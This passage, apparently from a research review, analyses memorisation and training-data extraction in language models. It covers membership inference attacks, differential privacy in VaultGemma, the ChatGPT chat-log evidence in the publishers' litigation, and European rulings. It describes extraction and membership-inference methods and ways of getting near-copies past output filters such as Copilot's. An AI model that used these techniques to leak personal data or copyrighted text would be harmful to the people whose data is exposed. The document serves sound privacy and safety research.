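To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues calculate a propensity score:

propensity score = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

Here f_p is the rate with non-adversarial inputs and f_c is the rate with training prefixes. For long matches in OLMo 3, the score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82, with no prompt and about 0.08 with everyday sentences. If the score is above 0.5, a test using only training prefixes would understate how often the model produces training text from non-adversarial inputs. The score is useful only alongside the two rates, because a model with rates of 0.01% in both settings would score 0.5, as would a model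 with rates of 40% in both.

The unprompted matches were mostly licences, code and templates. Of the 100 unprompted OLMo 3 outputs that the researchers inspected, 72 were coding exercises or other code. About 82% of all its unprompted outputs looked like code, and without those, the rate of long matches fell from 41.4% to 8.7%, compared with 6.3% for prefixes. Most of OLMo 3's gap between unprompted and prefixed outputs therefore arises because the model tends to write code when it has no prompt. Repetition in the corpus doesn't fully explain the higher unprompted rates. When only passages whose first 50 tokens occur once in the corpus are counted, Comma still produced more matches without a prompt (6.6% of outputs) than with prefixes (5.1%).

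The everyday sentences are closer to ordinary use than empty prompts, which chat users don't send. But they are not real requests, and the study did not test prompts that name a document's title or author. Repeated tries also matter, since 3.3% to 7.2% of the everyday sentences led to a long match at least once when the models continued each one ten times.

### The same number of copies, different extraction rates

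When the prompt was a prefix from a training document, most long matches in the output were to other documents. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs reproduced the next 50 tokens of the source document. The next table breaks down that rate by how often the full 100-token sequence occurs in the corpus, with the number of prompts in brackets.

| Model and corpus | Once | 2–9 times | 10 or more times |
|---|---|---|---|
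| Comma, Common Pile | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100.0% (2) |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Repetition increases extraction in every row, but text in the "10 or more" group was extracted in 48.5% of Comma's outputs and 2.8% of OLMo 3's. The Comma figure comes from just 26 prompts, and the group combines passages that have ten copies with any that have thousands.

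Dilution may also contribute. Dolma 3 is about 13 times larger than Comma's corpus, so ten copies make up a much smaller share of it. Comma also trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of 464 billion, so the average text appeared about four times in its training. Whatever the cause, a number of copies that indicates high risk in one model can't be used as a threshold for another.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

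Chat logs are the most direct evidence about ordinary use, but outsiders rarely get to search them. The copyright litigation against OpenAI is an exception. OpenAI proposed to search a sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders to produce the whole sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

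All the results below, including those of the publishers' experts, come from *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI's September brief in the news publishers' cases.

| Test | Whose experts | Result according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million conversations | OpenAI | 24 verbatim cases (0.00012%) |
| Analysis of user chats | The New York Times and Daily News | 0.00011% |
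| Analysis of user chats | Ziff Davis | 0.00002% |
| Analysis of user chats | Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% |
| Analysis of user chats | The Intercept | 0.000002% |
| Prompts about 710 random works, over 68,000 outputs | OpenAI | No verbatim cases |
| Over 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 random works | OpenAI | 2.3% of the works' content on average |
| Over 250 million adversarial prompts | The New York Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Parts of under 2.6% of their works; under 4.4% of each such work on average |

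The lowest rate, 0.000002%, would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that analysis must have used a larger sample or counted something other than conversations. The rates in the table may therefore not all have the same denominator.

The absence of matches in 68,000 outputs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the outputs concern only 710 works. Even if about 0.4% of the works were reproducible in this way, a random sample of 710 would have roughly a 5% chance of including none of them. PPC Land reports, citing OpenAI's brief, that the publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, so 0.4% would be over 40,000. The publishers' experts say that OpenAI trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million. If OpenAI's expert drew evenly from the full list, about 300 of the 710 were works that even the publishers' experts don't say OpenAI trained on.

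OpenAI describes the publishers' adversarial tests as extreme because they used non-public models and settings unavailable in ChatGPT. But the 250 million prompts may have covered millions of works. The New York Times alone asserts rights in about 6 million, so if the publishers' experts tried every work, they used at most about 40 prompts per work on average, while OpenAI's expert used about 500. A rate of just under 2.6% could also amount to more than 100,000 articles, even if the experts recovered only a small part of each.

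### The dispute over deleted logs

In a joint motion for sanctions, the publishers object to the sample itself (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and say they accepted 20 million because OpenAI misrepresented how hard its logs were to search. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after The New York Times sued, and kept deleting conversations after a court ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them. According to the motion, OpenAI replaced over a million conversations in the chosen sample because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

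The publishers also complain that the first version of the sample, produced in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions. The court called it unusable, and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. A search for exact wording can miss a copied sentence that contains a redaction, so the result may depend on which version an expert searched.

OpenAI argues that users own their conversations and can delete them to protect their privacy. According to a May 2025 court order, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), it also argued that it had kept tens of billions of conversations, so the small number it had destroyed could make little difference.

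Deletion biases the rate only if the missing conversations differ from the rest. People who ask for paywalled articles might, for example, delete their chats more often. If a third of all conversations were missing and contained copied text ten times as often as the others, the true rate would be four times the measured one, or about 0.0005%. The true rate would be ten times the measured one if the missing third had 28 times the rate of the rest. Selective deletion could therefore make the published figure seriously wrong, but it would have to be very selective to make verbatim copying of these articles common.

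The publishers also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages. That matters to their case, but text copied from a page during a chat isn't evidence of memorisation. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November that the judge had not yet ruled on the requests for judgment without a trial.

### What a rate per conversation leaves out

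Most of the 20 million conversations presumably had nothing to do with the publishers' articles. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited an estimate by the publishers and their expert that 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample contained relevant information, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. The 24 cases would be 2% to 12% of that number. The estimate dates from before the publishers received the sample, and "relevant" may cover much more than requests for an article. These percentages are therefore unreliable as rates, but they show how much the result depends on the denominator.

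The numerator is also narrow, because the experts searched only for the publishers' works. In the parallel book cases, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007%, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026). Neither figure includes the code, licences and encyclopedia text that dominated the long matches in other studies, so the share of ChatGPT conversations that reproduce training text of any kind could be higher than 0.00012%.

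The minimum length of a match also affects the count. The longest match OpenAI reports in one analysis is 29 words. That is about 39 tokens, which is too short to count under the 50-token standard. It would count under Aerni and colleagues' 50-character rule, as would many stock phrases. A search for verbatim text also misses close paraphrases.

Logs record what users received after the product's safeguards took effect. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim copies of articles, so a low rate of training text in the logs partly reflects those refusals.

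Finally, a tiny rate can still produce many cases. Applied to a billion conversations, OpenAI's figure gives:

1,000,000,000 × 24 / 20,000,000 = 1,200 conversations

The estimate of 1,200 rests on only 24 observed cases, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 770 to 1,800. The calculation assumes that the sample is representative and that the billion conversations involve the same mix of requests, models and safeguards. It covers only these publishers' works and uses the expert's definition of a match. Even if the assumptions hold, the total doesn't show whether ChatGPT reproduced 1,200 different articles once each or a few famous ones hundreds of times.

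## Membership inference and differential privacy

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It can work even if the model never reproduces the text. Unlike extraction, which recovers a text's content, it requires the tester to already have the text, and the tester learns only whether the model trained on it. Even that can be sensitive, because anyone who could show that a clinic's model had trained on a patient's record would learn that the clinic had treated that patient.

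The simplest attack sets a threshold on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Training lowers the loss on training text, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below the threshold. But predictable text also has a low loss. A legal disclaimer the model never saw may have a lower loss than a diary entry it trained on. Other attacks try to correct for this in different ways. The zlib attack divides the loss by the text's compressed size, Min-K% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, and the neighbourhood attack compares the text's loss with that of slightly altered copies. A reference attack subtracts the loss of a second model, the reference model, on the same text.

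All these attacks use the loss to detect any trace of training. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that this is a weaker requirement than being able to reproduce the text.

### Benchmarks that tested for dates

To test an attack, researchers need known members and non-members of the training data. Few developers publish their training data, so early benchmarks inferred membership from dates. WikiMIA, for example, treated Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and those from 2023 onwards as non-members. Some attacks reached an AUC above 0.8 on it, where 0.5 is random guessing. But an attack could score well on such a benchmark by detecting newer topics and vocabulary, whether or not the model had trained on the older pages.

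Duan, Suri and colleagues compared the two situations directly in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They attacked Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, and took non-members from the Pile's official test set. These non-members come from the same sources and period as the members. The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, over three years newer than the members. The table gives the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model.

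| Attack | Same period | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model and the source of the members were the same in both columns, so most of the apparent success came from the choice of non-members. On the same-period splits, no attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except GitHub code, where the best reached 0.717.

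Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores. Each text appears about once in a huge corpus, so it may have little effect on the model. Non-members also share a lot of wording with the training data. In the average Wikipedia non-member, over 30% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. When they kept only non-members with little overlap, the loss attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666, but the members and non-members then differed in more than membership.

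The attacks also failed on slightly altered training text. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each training text they sampled with a random token, then used a threshold that flags 10% of real non-members. The reference attack flagged under 1% of the altered texts. A writer who tested a draft that differed from the published version by one odd word could therefore get a negative result even if the model had trained on the original.

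*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested "blind" classifiers, which use only the text and not the model. On each of the eight benchmarks examined, a blind classifier beat the best published attack, which shows that high scores on these benchmarks need not depend on the model.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
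|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Project Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, checking whether a page mentioned any date from 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. The classifier in the table used the words on the page. The Gutenberg benchmark had matched its books by original publication date, but the Gutenberg website had since changed the format of its prefaces, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". Without the formatting, a blind classifier still identified 16.6% of members.

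These results show that we can't tell from the benchmark scores whether the published attacks get any membership information from the model, because an attack that ignored the model could score even higher.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a checkpoint saved partway through training. Text used before the checkpoint supplies the members, and text scheduled for later supplies the non-members. Developers shuffle the data before training starts, so the two groups differ only by chance. Blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split of the Pile, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters scored between 0.487 and 0.513. The standard error was about 0.013, so the test could have missed an advantage as small as the one Duan and colleagues measured (a score of 0.516),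 but it rules out scores like those on the older benchmarks.

### Stronger attacks

An attack can also score near chance because it is a poor attack. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this possibility with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. It works out what loss to expect for each text separately:

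1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so that about half of them train on any given text.
2. Record that text's loss in the models that trained on it and in those that didn't.
3. Measure its loss in the target model, and calculate which of the two groups that loss fits better.

One study trained over 4,000 GPT-2-type models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models per membership inference attack. When each model made one pass over an amount of data suited to its size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The AUC didn't rise steadily with size, as the 85-million-parameter model was the most vulnerable and the 489-million-parameter model the least. When every model trained on the same amount of data, however, larger models were more vulnerable. Repeating the data clearly raised the AUC, which reached 0.797 for a 140-million-parameter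 model after ten passes.

Strong attacks can detect membership in pretrained models, but their predictions about single texts are unreliable. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* examined the 1,000 texts that the LiRA attack rated most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, and found that 287 were not. For many texts that were in the training data, the average chance of a correct prediction was close to 50%, and retraining the model with the data in a different order could reverse the prediction. The final version of the paper reports that many decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

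The 713 real members in that group were also practically impossible to extract. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of generating its next 50 tokens. A failed extraction test therefore doesn't show that membership is undetectable.

The OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues compares weak and strong attacks more fairly because it ran them on the same model and the same matched pairs of inserted and held-out documents. For documents inserted once, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.519, and the best attack without a reference model had 0.566. Subtracting the loss of a control model trained without the insertions raised the AUC to 0.767. The 0.519 therefore reflects the weakness of the loss attack and would not have been good evidence of privacy.

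An outsider would not have such a perfect control. But replacing it with a model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.745. Using the checkpoint from before the insertions, which anyone can download, gave an AUC of only 0.603.

### One document or a whole collection

An AUC of 0.767 is far too low to justify accusing a developer of using a particular document. At a threshold that flagged 1% of non-members, Banaei and colleagues caught 3.8% of members. The reliability of a flag also depends on how common members are among the texts tested. At that threshold, 79% of flagged documents are members if half of the texts tested are members, but only 0.8% are if members make up 0.2% of the texts.

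The attack's success also depends on the type of document. With a separate threshold for each source, it identified 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full research papers. Training had raised the probability of both by similar amounts on average, but the increase varied much more among papers than among posts.

Combining evidence from many documents makes it easier to detect whether a model trained on them. With the control model as reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a 5% false-positive rate. With the downloadable checkpoint as reference, the same result took 87 pairs. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that attacks on language models work only when the tester presents several documents together.

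Unsuitable controls can invalidate this kind of test, however many documents it uses. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 research papers with Stack Exchange posts, using only documents the model had not trained on. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, because adding other papers to the training data had made the model assign higher probability to all research papers. A publisher with thousands of articles would have the same problem if it had no comparable unpublished articles to use as controls.

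Repeated text is much easier to detect. Wei and colleagues ran four attacks that use no reference model on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on the larger corpus, testing them on planted book passages, biographies and exam questions.

| Copies in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.58 |
| 4 | 0.55–0.73 |
| 16 | 0.72–0.94 |
| 64 | 0.99–1.00 |

A near-chance result on text that occurs once in the training data is weak evidence of how well the same attack would work on a widely copied article, even in the same model.

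### A guarantee that covers unknown attacks

Even if many attacks on a model fail, a later one may succeed. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much any one piece of data can affect the trained model. Developers usually do this at each training step by calculating how each example would change the parameters, shrinking any change above a fixed size, and adding random noise to the total.

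The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one unit of data, such as one sequence of tokens. For any set S of possible trained models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. Smaller values give stronger privacy.

To apply this to membership inference, let D contain the text in question and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models for which an attack would answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, the chance of flagging a text that was in the data. The one on the right is its false-positive rate. So:

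true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can identify at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%, of members, compared with 1% by guessing. The definition holds for every possible S, so this limit applies to every attack on the finished model, including those not yet invented.

Differential privacy also limits extraction. Suppose one training sequence contains a random four-digit code. If the model was not trained on that sequence, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the code. With ε = 2, training on the sequence can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 10,000.

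The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of what real attacks achieve. Applying the definition in both directions shows that ε = 2 permits an AUC of up to 0.88, above the 0.767 that Banaei and colleagues measured overall in a model without this protection. Their plain attack identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate, also below the 7.4% that ε = 2 would allow. Adjusting each score for its random variation raised the figure to 8.8%, and adding separate thresholds for each source raised it to 31.4%. In a model with the guarantee, no refinement could take an attack on a protected unit past 7.4% at that false positive rate.

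### What VaultGemma protects

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter open-weight model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, on the 13-trillion-token dataset it had used for Gemma 2. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than to a document or a person. Google's software packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. A novel of 100,000 tokens would fill about 98 sequences, each with its own guarantee, and an attacker could combine the evidence from all of them. If someone's address appears on 20 web pages, the ε = 2 guarantee doesn't cover the address as a whole. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* product page lists the sequence-level guarantee under "Helps ensure privacy compliance", but privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give rights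 to individual people.

Repeated text weakens the protection in the same way. The guarantee treats two copies of a sequence as separate units, and Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, although it used most sources fewer than three times. By a general rule, the guarantee for k copies together replaces ε with kε (δ also grows, but remains negligible here). At 1% false positives:

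- One copy: e² × 1% ≈ 7.4%
- Two copies: e⁴ × 1% ≈ 55%
- Three copies: e⁶ × 1% ≈ 403%, which no longer limits anything

VaultGemma's stated guarantee is too weak to usefully rule out leaks of text that occurs three times, though this doesn't mean that the model leaks such text. Developers could protect whole documents or people by limiting the combined influence of all the sequences from each one, but this would generally require more noise for the same ε.

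Google also ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples, spread evenly over the sources. It found no exact matches, and no approximate ones with up to 10% of the text changed. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount. The result is consistent with the privacy guarantee, but a sample of this kind contains few heavily repeated passages, which the guarantee protects least. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that the test therefore probably misses the sequences the model is most likely to have memorised. Even for text sampled in the same way, finding no matches in a million samples is compatible with a memorisation rate of up to about three in a million.

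The protection came with a large loss of quality. The table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores (%) with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

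Google's report compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, but SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that the model allows differential privacy "without any performance hit".

VaultGemma also made more factual errors than Gemma 3 1B in later tests. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reported factual accuracy for answers on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between the two Gemma models, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe.

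## From measured rates to claims in model reports, regulation and court

Google found no memorisation when it tested VaultGemma on about a million samples of training text. Diwan and colleagues ran nearly the same test on 14,460 passages that a model was much more likely to have memorised. Each 100-token passage occurred at least five times in the Pile, and its first half was always followed by the same second half. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and 12.7% when up to a tenth of the tokens could differ. Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9% exactly.

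Google's figure of zero for VaultGemma is an average that heavily repeated text barely affects, while Diwan and colleagues' 7.6% applies only to text they picked for being repeated. Neither is the model's overall memorisation rate. Diwan and colleagues tested no unseen passages, so predictable wording may explain some of the completions. In a second test, 2 of 200 simple requests for contact details produced information about real people. They don't count this as calibrated evidence of memorisation because they couldn't check the training data.

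### What developers test and report

Developers who publish a memorisation rate usually give an average from a version of the standard test. The table covers *Gemma* (2024), *Gemma 2* (2024), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *Gemini 2.5* (2025), along with Google's results for Gemma 3. An approximate match may differ from the training text by up to 10%.

| Model | Text tested | Match rule | Result |
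|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Samples of the training data | 50 tokens, exact or approximate | Similar to Google's older PaLM models; about 50% more text under the approximate rule |
| Gemma 2 | Uniform sample of the whole dataset | Exact or approximate | Below 0.1% |
| Llama 3 405B | Training sequences that occur with different frequencies | Exact | About 1.1% for 50-token sequences and 3.9% for 1,000-token ones |
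| Gemini 2.5 | Over 700,000 documents from different sources | 50 tokens, exact or approximate | "Much lower" than earlier models, shown only on a chart |
| Gemma 3 | Large sample spread evenly over the sources | 50 tokens, exact or approximate | Much lower than earlier models; about 24 approximate matches for each exact one |

Google described the test in its first Gemma report as a reasonable upper bound on memorisation. Hayes and colleagues conclude instead that a single greedy attempt probably underestimates what a tester could extract. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that the tests of Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 all relied on greedy decoding.

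Google's low average memorisation rate for Gemini 2.5 is compatible with Ahmed and colleagues' recovery of most of a *Harry Potter* book from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google drew its 700,000 documents uniformly from a training set of one billion, each document had a 0.07% chance of selection. With one test passage per document, even a completely memorised novel in the sample would have added one match in 700,000.

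Google also scanned the passages that Gemini 2.5 had completed and found no personal information. Its scanning tool tends to flag too much, which strengthens the result. But Google may have had few passages to scan. At a memorisation rate of 0.01%, for example, 700,000 samples would yield 70 completed passages. Finding no personal information in 70 passages is compatible with a true share of up to about 4% of completed passages containing it.

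Google reported that 0.00026% of Gemma 2's memorised data contained lower-severity personal information. This figure is more plausibly a share of all the passages tested than of the memorised ones alone, which makes it much weaker reassurance about what the model memorised. For a single case to be 0.00026% of memorised passages, there would have to be about 385,000 of them. At a memorisation rate below 0.1%, Google would have had to test over 385 million passages to find that many.

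Meta found that Llama 3 memorised its training data at roughly the same rate as Llama 2 models of similar size. Yet in the study of 200 books, Llama 3 models typically memorised more of a given book than Llama 2 models did. The average rate can therefore stay stable while memorisation of particular works changes greatly.

Comparisons between models also depend on the text used. Google first compared Gemma with PaLM using text that both had trained on. Gemma's memorisation rate was much lower, but only because the two training sets had little in common. Sampling each model's own training data avoids this problem, but then a lower rate in a newer model may come from a change in the data.

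The Gemma and Llama 3 rates are for base models, while most people use a chat product. For Gemini, Google also tried 3,750 prompts of the kind that had disrupted ChatGPT's chat behaviour in 2023. They disrupted the Gemini 2.5 models' chat behaviour about 59% of the time. Roughly 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data, often boilerplate code or web content. If that figure is a share of outputs, about four outputs matched. The result shows only that one known attack recovered little training data.

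Some later reports draw broader conclusions from different procedures. *Apertus* found no memorisation of passages that its models had seen up to 128 times, with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens. Text that appears on thousands of web pages falls outside that range. *Apertus* also used an average similarity score over 500-token continuations, so a 50-token passage recited exactly would make up only a tenth of the text compared.

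*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a 41-billion-token collection of Portuguese web pages and concludes that a model given additional training on it shows "minimal" memorisation. For over 99% of sampled documents, the model's output matched six or fewer words in a row. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the rest could still amount to up to 410,000 documents across the collection. Stronger evidence for the conclusion is that the model's predecessor, which had not had this additional training, matched the documents about as closely.

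Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no memorisation rate. The developers say only that they filtered the training data, partly to reduce "the risk of recitation". Gemma 3's rate can't be used instead, because a new model trained on different data may memorise more or less.

### Why blocking exact matches isn't enough

A developer can put a filter between the model and the user. The simplest kind compares each output with the training data and blocks exact matches. It can miss a phone number whose spacing has changed, even though the number reveals the same information.

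Daphne Ippolito and colleagues first demonstrated this problem in 2022. They built a filter that stopped a model from producing any run of tokens above a set length that also occurred in its training data, but the model still produced near-copies with small changes in wording or format. They also got near-copies past the coding assistant GitHub Copilot's own filter by prompting for text in a slightly different style.

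Later work measured how much memorisation exact matching misses. Borkar and colleagues counted a continuation as a near-copy if it scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. Under this rule, about three times as many fine-tuning sequences counted as memorised, with rates of 7.2% for code and 1.9% for conversations. Google used a different rule for near-copies and found a ratio of about 1.5 for the first Gemma models and 24 for Gemma 3. Here too, no fixed factor converts the exact-match rate into the near-copy rate.

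In the *Gemini 2.5* report, Google calls approximate memorisation "a less severe form". The copying may be less accurate, but it isn't necessarily less harmful to the people affected. Lemley and Cooper note that copyright infringement doesn't require an identical copy. Similarly, output that differs from the training text by only a comma can still reveal somebody's address.

A filter with looser matching catches more near-copies but also blocks more quotations and stock phrases. It also protects only the product that runs it, and Ahmed and colleagues got at least some book text past the filters of all four products they tested.

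### European regulators

The GDPR gives people rights over data that relate to them, so it matters whether a model has memorised personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens and turns it into numerical relationships, which in the authority's view no longer relate to an identifiable person. On this view, people could demand the correction or deletion of a chatbot's outputs, but not of the model itself.

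The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position that December. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and authorities must judge each case. To call a model anonymous, a developer has to show that two things are very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
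- that someone could obtain such data through prompts, whether deliberately or not.

The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

The experimental evidence fits the board's approach better. The Hubble models also stored their training text only as numerical relationships between tokens, but they could produce the email addresses from planted biographies when testers supplied just a name. Storing text this way therefore doesn't guarantee that a model holds no personal data. The Hubble result doesn't show that every model holds everyone's data either, so a case-by-case test makes sense.

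An average memorisation rate is weak evidence under that test, because a person whose details appear on hundreds of pages faces a much higher risk than the average. A developer would need to test repeated records, near-copies and multiple attempts. The developer of an open-weight model would also need to consider what someone with full access to the parameters could do.

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, agree to adopt proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn users against them. The code doesn't specify what counts as a match, how to test for matches or what rate is acceptable. A developer could meet these commitments with a good output filter even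 if the model's parameters still encoded entire books.

### What the courts relied on

Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025, in cases involving different models and evidence. In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple prompts had led ChatGPT to produce the lyrics, which the court considered too long and distinctive for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the models represented them as probabilities. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Lemley and Cooper wrote.

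If a model outputs lyrics that are long enough and didn't come from the prompt or a web search, it is sound to infer that the model memorised them. This inference supports a finding about those nine songs in the models at issue. A songwriter whose lyrics the models had never reproduced would need separate evidence.

The photo agency Getty Images argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI, was an infringing copy of its works under UK law. The High Court accepted that the model's weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of its training images. It held that a model that had never stored or reproduced the works could not be an infringing copy. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal.

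The technical finding doesn't settle what should happen when a model has memorised an image. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't store *Harry Potter* as a text file either, yet it can reproduce the book. The judgment was based on the evidence and arguments that Getty brought, and it can't establish that image models never memorise, because researchers had extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion by 2023.

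The New York cases against OpenAI concern the broader question of whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, which US law allows without the copyright holder's permission. Hendrix reports that the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November 2026. The two sides rely on different measurements of memorisation. OpenAI stresses how rarely its chat logs contain copied articles, while the publishers stress the text their adversarial prompts recovered.

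OpenAI has published excerpts from 20 of the briefs, all supporting fair use, including one from the US government. Rijo (2026) observes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the company mentioned none that supported the publishers. It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. Under that argument, ChatGPT could infringe copyright by copying text that its model had never memorised.

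### When a model counts as a copy

According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. Judges have dismissed the simpler claim that a model infringes every work it trained on. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find a copy only where it is straightforward to extract the work. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

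US law defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. A compressed file qualifies, even though it looks nothing like the original, because it yields the same work every time. A word processor doesn't contain every novel someone could type with it, because the typist has to supply the words. Lemley and Cooper place language models between these cases and divide the works in the models' training data into three groups.

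The first group contains works such as *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which Llama 3.1 70B reproduces almost completely from a short opening, with the same result each time. They think a court would probably find a copy in the model in such cases. The second group contains works such as *Sandman Slim*. When they gave the model the first few sentences, it wrote a different story, although it used the hero's name, which was not in the prompt. They see no copy of that book in the model.

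The third group is harder. Suppose a passage appears once in a thousand tries. Nobody would claim that the model stores the other 999 outputs, so Lemley and Cooper find it odd to claim that it stores the one that matches. In their view, the model holds the ingredients and creates the copy when it generates the passage. They call this conclusion tentative and acknowledge one reason to treat the matching output differently, which is that it might have a probability of one in a thousand while each of the others had a probability of one in a hundred million.

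They also recognise that the choice of search method poses a problem for a test of what the model contains. Beam search can often find such a one-in-a-thousand passage at the first attempt, so the same parameters could count as a copy or not depending on which method a court considered. A better search method could therefore create a copy without any change to the model.

Lemley and Cooper also overstate how likely Llama is to reproduce individual passages of *Harry Potter*, the best-known example of its memorisation. They write that the probability of extracting each 50-token passage is over 95% throughout *Harry Potter* and *1984*. In the study they rely on, passages with a probability of at least 50% cover only 43% of the *Harry Potter* book, and coverage is 96.3% when the threshold is 0.1%. The error doesn't undermine their legal argument, because beam search did recover the book.

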